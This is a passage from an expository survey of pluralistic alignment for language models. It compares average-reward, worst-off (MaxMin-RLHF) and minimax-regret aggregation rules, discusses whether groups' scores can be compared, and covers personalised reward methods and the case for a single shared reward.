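A distribution over rankings is most directly useful for the distributional aim, because the policy can draw a ranking at random and give its top response. Steering also requires information about the user. The Overton aim requires knowing which responses people find acceptable, which rankings don't show. Nobody here ranks the response "Both" first, and its second place doesn't show whether people find it acceptable or merely less bad than the alternative. Asking people whether each response is acceptable, as Chua and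 colleagues did in Malaysia, would provide this information.

If the developer draws the window too wide, an Overton-pluralistic model gives weak positions the same standing as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has. Steering requires someone to decide which perspectives to allow, and steering by broad labels such as nationality can produce stereotypes. Distributional pluralism suits a researcher simulating a survey, but a harmful opinion held by 5% of the population would appear in 5% of responses, and a user who asked for the same advice twice could get opposite answers.

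Sorensen and colleagues also found signs, in models that are now several generations old, that alignment training moves models away from the distributional aim. They compared models' answers to multiple-choice survey questions with people's answers, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions. For the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, the distance from US respondents rose from 0.36 before alignment training to 0.52 after it, while for GPT-3 it rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. The distance between US and Japanese respondents was 0.26, and every model tested was further than that from both groups, even before alignment training.

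Later research has developed each aim. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present several viewpoints, whereas an earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to summarise their outputs. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) treats personalisation as steerable pluralism in which the model adopts the user's own perspective. Halpern and colleagues point out that an ensemble of reward models can serve any of the aims, because a developer can show several models' preferred outputs side by side, choose the model that best matches the user, or sample one at random.

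### Average reward, the worst-off group and the smallest regret

A developer who knows nothing about the user, or who wants everyone to get the same answer, needs a rule for combining the groups' preferences. Three common rules lead to different responses to the question on meat if the groups value the responses as follows.

| | No | Both | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the 70% group | 5 | 4 | 2 |
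| Value to the 30% group | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest regret | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Maximising average reward selects No. The worst-off rule, which maximises the value to whichever group gets least, selects Yes. Minimising the largest regret selects Both, where a group's regret is the value of its favourite response minus the value of the response it gets.

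Sorensen and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from the average to the worst-off rule. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ are the positive values that $n$ people place on a response, its overall value is

$$w_\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}.$$

This is the average when $\alpha = 0$, and it approaches the geometric mean as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the lowest individual value as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. A larger $\alpha$ penalises inequality more heavily. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the second has a geometric mean of 1.73 and a lowest value of 1.

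### MaxMin-RLHF

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models with the worst-off rule. Its algorithm first fits a mixture of reward models, using a version of expectation-maximization that assigns each annotator to exactly one model, so it needs annotator identifiers. It then alternates between finding the group with the lowest average score under the current policy and updating the policy to raise that score.

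In a small experiment with GPT-2, 80% of simulated annotators preferred film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% preferred short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while one trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. Neither group cared about the other's criterion, so a short positive review satisfied both. The experiment shows that MaxMin-RLHF can satisfy a minority preference that training on a single reward neglects, but not how it handles preferences that conflict.

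A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups with different preferences, and the fitting procedure assigned every annotator to the right group after four rounds. The table shows the results for one of three datasets. Win rates are against the original Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 as judge.

| Training | Reward accuracy, first group | Reward accuracy, second group | Win rate, first group | Win rate, second group |
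|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, groups 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, groups 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the single reward model predicted the second group's preferences less accurately than chance. This is good evidence that a pooled reward can neglect a minority. The evidence for the worst-off rule is weaker. Chakraborty and colleagues fitted their mixture to evenly split groups, so the fairest comparison is with the 1:1 policy. MaxMin-RLHF did better for both groups on all three datasets, but five of the six gains were 3 points or less. The test used 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

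They also prove what they call an impossibility result. The policy trained on a single reward must do worse for each distinctive group than that group's own best policy, and the lower bound on the shortfall rises as the group's share of the annotators falls. But whenever two groups have different best policies, any single policy, including one trained with the worst-off rule, falls short for at least one of them. The theorem therefore supports serving groups separately as much as it supports a fairer compromise.

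*MPO* (2025) states that training several reward models and running reinforcement learning against them takes a lot of compute, and that balancing competing objectives can make training unstable.

The worst-off rule also depends on finding the right groups. The two mixtures described earlier produce the same distribution over rankings of A, B and C. Both groups in the first mixture favour A, but the second contains a 20% group that tends to rank A last. If the developer shifts each group's scores to average zero, the worst-off rule selects A under the first mixture and B or C under the second, although A has the highest average reward under both. A developer who uses the second mixture when the first is correct could therefore reject the most popular response to protect a group that doesn't exist.

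### Minimising the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues, who developed EM-DPO, use regret instead. Their second algorithm, MinMax-DPO, takes the policies that EM-DPO has learned for each type of annotator and looks for a policy that minimises the largest regret across the types (*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025). Regret compares what each type gets only with what it could have had, so a type that values every response at close to zero does not automatically control the outcome.

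Oddly, adding a response that the rule does not choose can still change which response it does choose, because a group's regret depends on the available alternatives. Suppose someone writes a harsher attack on meat-eating that is worth 5 to the 30% group and 0 to the 70% group. It becomes the smaller group's favourite, raising that group's regret to 5 for No, 4 for Both and 3 for Yes. The larger group's regrets for those responses are still 0, 1 and 3, and its regret for the new response is 5. Yes now has the smallest maximum regret, so the rule chooses it instead of Both. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes the related point that a regret bound for one set of options does not generally hold for another.

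### Can different groups' scores be compared?

All these rules treat a 2-point gain for one group as equal to a 2-point gain for another. Comparisons alone do not justify this, because different scores can produce the same choices. Adding a constant to all of a group's scores changes none of its choices. Multiplying the scores by a positive number also changes none of them if the group's members always choose the response they value more. The table shows how such changes to the 30% group's scores affect the choice of a single response.

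| Scores of the 30% group for No, Both and Yes | Average reward | Worst-off rule | Smallest largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (original) | No | Yes | Both |
| 3, 4, 5 (add 3) | No | Both | Both |
| 5, 6, 7 (add 5) | No | No | Both |
| 0, 5, 10 (multiply by 5) | Yes | Both | Yes |

Adding a constant to one group's scores can make the worst-off rule choose any of the three responses. It doesn't affect which response average reward or regret selects, but multiplying one group's scores can. MaxMin-RLHF's algorithm compares raw scores from separately fitted reward models, so it needs a further assumption about where each group's zero point lies.

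Shirali and colleagues base their case for average reward on these unknown constants. Let $\mathbf{r}(y)$ list every group's score for response $y$, and let $f$ be the rule that combines such a list into one number. Nobody knows the list $\mathbf{c}$ of constants that belong on the groups' scores, so the gap between two responses should not depend on it:

$$f(\mathbf{r}_2+\mathbf{c}) - f(\mathbf{r}_1+\mathbf{c}) = f(\mathbf{r}_2) - f(\mathbf{r}_1).$$

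Let $g(\mathbf{r}) = f(\mathbf{r}) - f(\mathbf{0})$. Setting $\mathbf{r}_1 = \mathbf{0}$ then gives $g(\mathbf{r}_2+\mathbf{c}) = g(\mathbf{r}_2) + g(\mathbf{c})$, and the only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums. Shirali and colleagues state the theorem in terms of the order of responses rather than the gaps between them. That version also allows other rules, such as the cube of a weighted sum, which produces the same order as the sum. But a policy trained under the usual penalised objective depends on the gaps, so weighted sums are the relevant rules for training.

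A developer could reject some of the argument's premises, including the premise that nothing fixes the zero of each group's scale. If the developer decided that a refusal to answer is worth 0 to everybody, the worst-off rule would give a definite result. Whether a refusal leaves everyone equally well off is a moral judgement that comparisons can't settle.

Another premise is that scores relate to choices in the same way for every group. Under a shared Bradley-Terry model, equal gaps in score give equal choice probabilities, so every group's scores have the same unit. But people differ in how consistently they choose. Imai and colleagues note that methods for diverse preferences generally assume that everyone expresses preferences with the same strength or reliability. If two groups care equally about an outcome but one chooses more consistently, the Bradley-Terry model gives that group larger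 scores and therefore more influence on the average. Without a shared unit, the average is no better defined than the worst-off rule.

The theorem also assumes that a response's combined score depends only on the groups' scores for that response. Shirali and colleagues acknowledge that the Borda count is exempt because it takes the other responses into account. Regret should be exempt for the same reason, since it subtracts a group's score for a response from that group's highest score for any response, which cancels the unknown constant. The theorem therefore rules out MaxMin-RLHF's objective unless something sets the zero point of each group's scores, but it does not rule out MinMax-DPO's.

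### Rankings, ratings and intensity

Rankings don't show how intense a preference is. Someone who ranks No above Both might find Both nearly as good or deeply offensive. A developer who averages each response's position across the rankings of Mallows components therefore assumes that each step down matters equally to everyone. Plackett-Luce components have scores, but these measure intensity only if people who care more also choose more consistently.

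Asking for ratings does not remove the difficulty. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) explains that on a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. In a task such as translation, a shared pair of reference answers, one correct and one incorrect, might fix the ends of the scale, but few people would agree on such references for a question about meat. *PEBS* (2026) estimates a correction for how each annotator compresses, stretches and shifts the scale. This can remove habits in the use of numbers, but an annotator may use a narrow range out of caution or because they care less, and the ratings look the same in both cases.

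One simple assumption is that all groups have an equal stake in each prompt. The developer then rescales each group's scores so that its least favourite response gets 0 and its favourite gets 1.

| | No | Both | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% group, rescaled | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 30% group, rescaled | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Value to the worse-off group | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Each group's regret is now 1 minus its value, so the worst-off rule and the regret rule always select the same option, which here is Both. The assumption is fair in that nobody gains influence by having a wide range of scores. But it gives a mild preference about formatting as much weight as a strong moral conviction, so it would give the wrong answer in the Pell Grant example, where one group has much more at stake. Sorensen and colleagues also note that some philosophers think certain values cannot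 be traded off against one another at all, in which case no choice of scale would help.

### Learning what a new user wants

A policy that adapts to each user avoids some of these compromises. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) studies models that take as input how much a user cares about each of several objectives. If such a model can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy for every possible weighting of the objectives, it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case result. Its average shortfall can't exceed $\varepsilon$ either, so it matters much less whether we optimise for the average or the worst case. However, the model needs each user's weighting, which is difficult to find out.

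*Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller et al., 2026) proposes a method for robots that works without knowing who supplied each comparison. A network turns every recorded movement $\tau$ into a vector $\phi(\tau)$. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected movement's vector from the chosen movement's. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions $w_1, w_2, \dots$ along which these differences vary most, such as speed versus caution. The method assumes that each person's reward is a weighted sum of these directions.

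A new user answers some comparisons, and the algorithm gives direction $i$ the weight

$$k_i = \frac{\exp\big(\overline{\log \sigma(w_i \cdot d)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\overline{\log \sigma(w_j \cdot d)}\big)},$$

where $d$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected movements and the bar denotes an average over the user's answers. A direction that predicts those answers well gets a larger weight, much as a component does in MiCRo's second training stage. But because the formula averages the logarithms instead of adding them, ten equally informative answers give the same weights as one.

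The algorithm works without estimating how common two opposite tastes are, which anonymous votes on pairs cannot show. It keeps both $w_i$ and $-w_i$ as possible tastes and uses the new user's answers to choose between them. Without annotator identities, the crowd's votes contribute little to finding the directions. Reversing a vote changes $d$ to $-d$, which has the same squared length along every direction, so the votes can affect the principal components only through the average of $d$. A direction might therefore reflect how much the movements differ rather than what people disagree about.

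Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated driving, reaching, humanoid and kitchen tasks. They report that it predicted new users' choices more accurately than an earlier method that needs annotator identities, and that it needed far fewer resources to train. The result supports the idea that a few answers from the user can replace knowing which groups make up the crowd, at least when the objectives are few and well defined. The result doesn't provide the population shares that distributional pluralism or average reward need.

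Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, applies a similar idea to language models but requires annotator identities. The method learns $K$ basic reward functions that share most of their parameters, and represents each person's reward as a weighted sum of them. Such a model is called low-rank because $K$ weights are enough to describe a person. Once the basic functions are learned, adding a new person requires estimating only those weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough.

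The personal reward models then serve as a jury. The language model writes several candidate responses, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a response does not change the result. This rule repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first places. Since the vote uses only each juror's ranking, the zero point and scale of a juror's rewards do not affect the result. The drawback is that the vote also ignores how strongly jurors prefer one response to another. On the question about meat, a jury split 70/30 would choose No under instant runoff and under the three other rules Freedman tried.

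To update the jury as society changes, the developer can periodically ask new participants some of the original questions, estimate their weights and add them to the pool of jurors. Freedman demonstrated this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, who gave different weights to values such as care, equality, authority and purity. The choice of jurors and voting rule could substantially change the outcome. Because the annotators' moral weights were assumed, this proof of concept can't show how well the method would track real social change. The basic reward functions also stay fixed, so the system could miss a value on which the original annotators did not differ.

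### The case for one shared reward

Training a single reward on majority labels is still common. Alternatives are difficult to choose and fit, and there are several other reasons to prefer one shared reward.

How to treat disagreement depends on the purpose of annotation. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the developer's own judgement, providing evidence about some fact, and exercising authority as representatives of the public. If annotators are applying the developer's standards, a split vote suggests unclear instructions or a mistake, and one score is the natural target. If they provide evidence, pooling their judgements makes sense as long as their errors aren't all in the same direction. Disagreement gives a minority a claim to influence the result only if annotators have authority. The same person can fill different roles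 on different prompts, for example by checking an algorithm on one and judging a moral argument on the next.

Facts and safety are the clearest cases for a shared standard. Shirali and colleagues note that a universal policy may be preferable where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. A chatbot should not change its account of the nutrients in beef to suit a user's view on eating it. This justifies limits on pluralism, but not a single reward in every case. A developer could use one shared reward to exclude false or dangerous responses and a distribution of preferences to choose among the rest. Sorensen and colleagues also favour customisation within bounds. Those bounds are hard to draw, since even a factual question such as the date of Malaysia's independence has two defensible answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists combining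 fair aggregation with hard safety constraints as an unsolved problem.

Personalisation might also narrow the range of information users see and reinforce what they already believe, as Halpern and colleagues warn. The risk depends on what the system personalises. In the study that sorted the causes of diverging preferences, the most common cause was verbosity, and giving users shorter answers does not in itself isolate them from opposing views. A developer could adapt length and format to the user while presenting several views on contested moral questions, although a shorter answer may leave out the opposing view.

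Extreme views cause trouble for nearly every rule. Sampling in proportion to the population reproduces them, steering can produce them on request, and a worst-off rule can give a tiny group a veto. Average reward is vulnerable to what Sorensen and colleagues call fanatical influence, though the Borda count behind an ordinary reward model is less so. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* also raises the possibility that subgroup models could be targeted for manipulation. A reward model trained on 50 people's votes is easier to distort than one trained on 5,000. Developers can cap each person's influence. They can also drop outlying ensemble members, but this risks silencing a real minority.

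Cost is a weaker objection than it once was. Shirali and colleagues expect individual reward models to be expensive to train and store, and most users supply too few comparisons to fit one. Low-rank models need only a handful of numbers per user. However, a jury still has to score several candidate responses for every prompt, which makes each reply more expensive, and someone has to collect comparisons with annotator identities.

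A single-score reward model can also take account of wishes stated in the prompt, such as "keep it short" or "argue from the standpoint of animal rights", so it can handle many differences between users without a mixture. This does not help when users do not state their wishes, or when the developer has to decide what the model should tell a user who has expressed no view.
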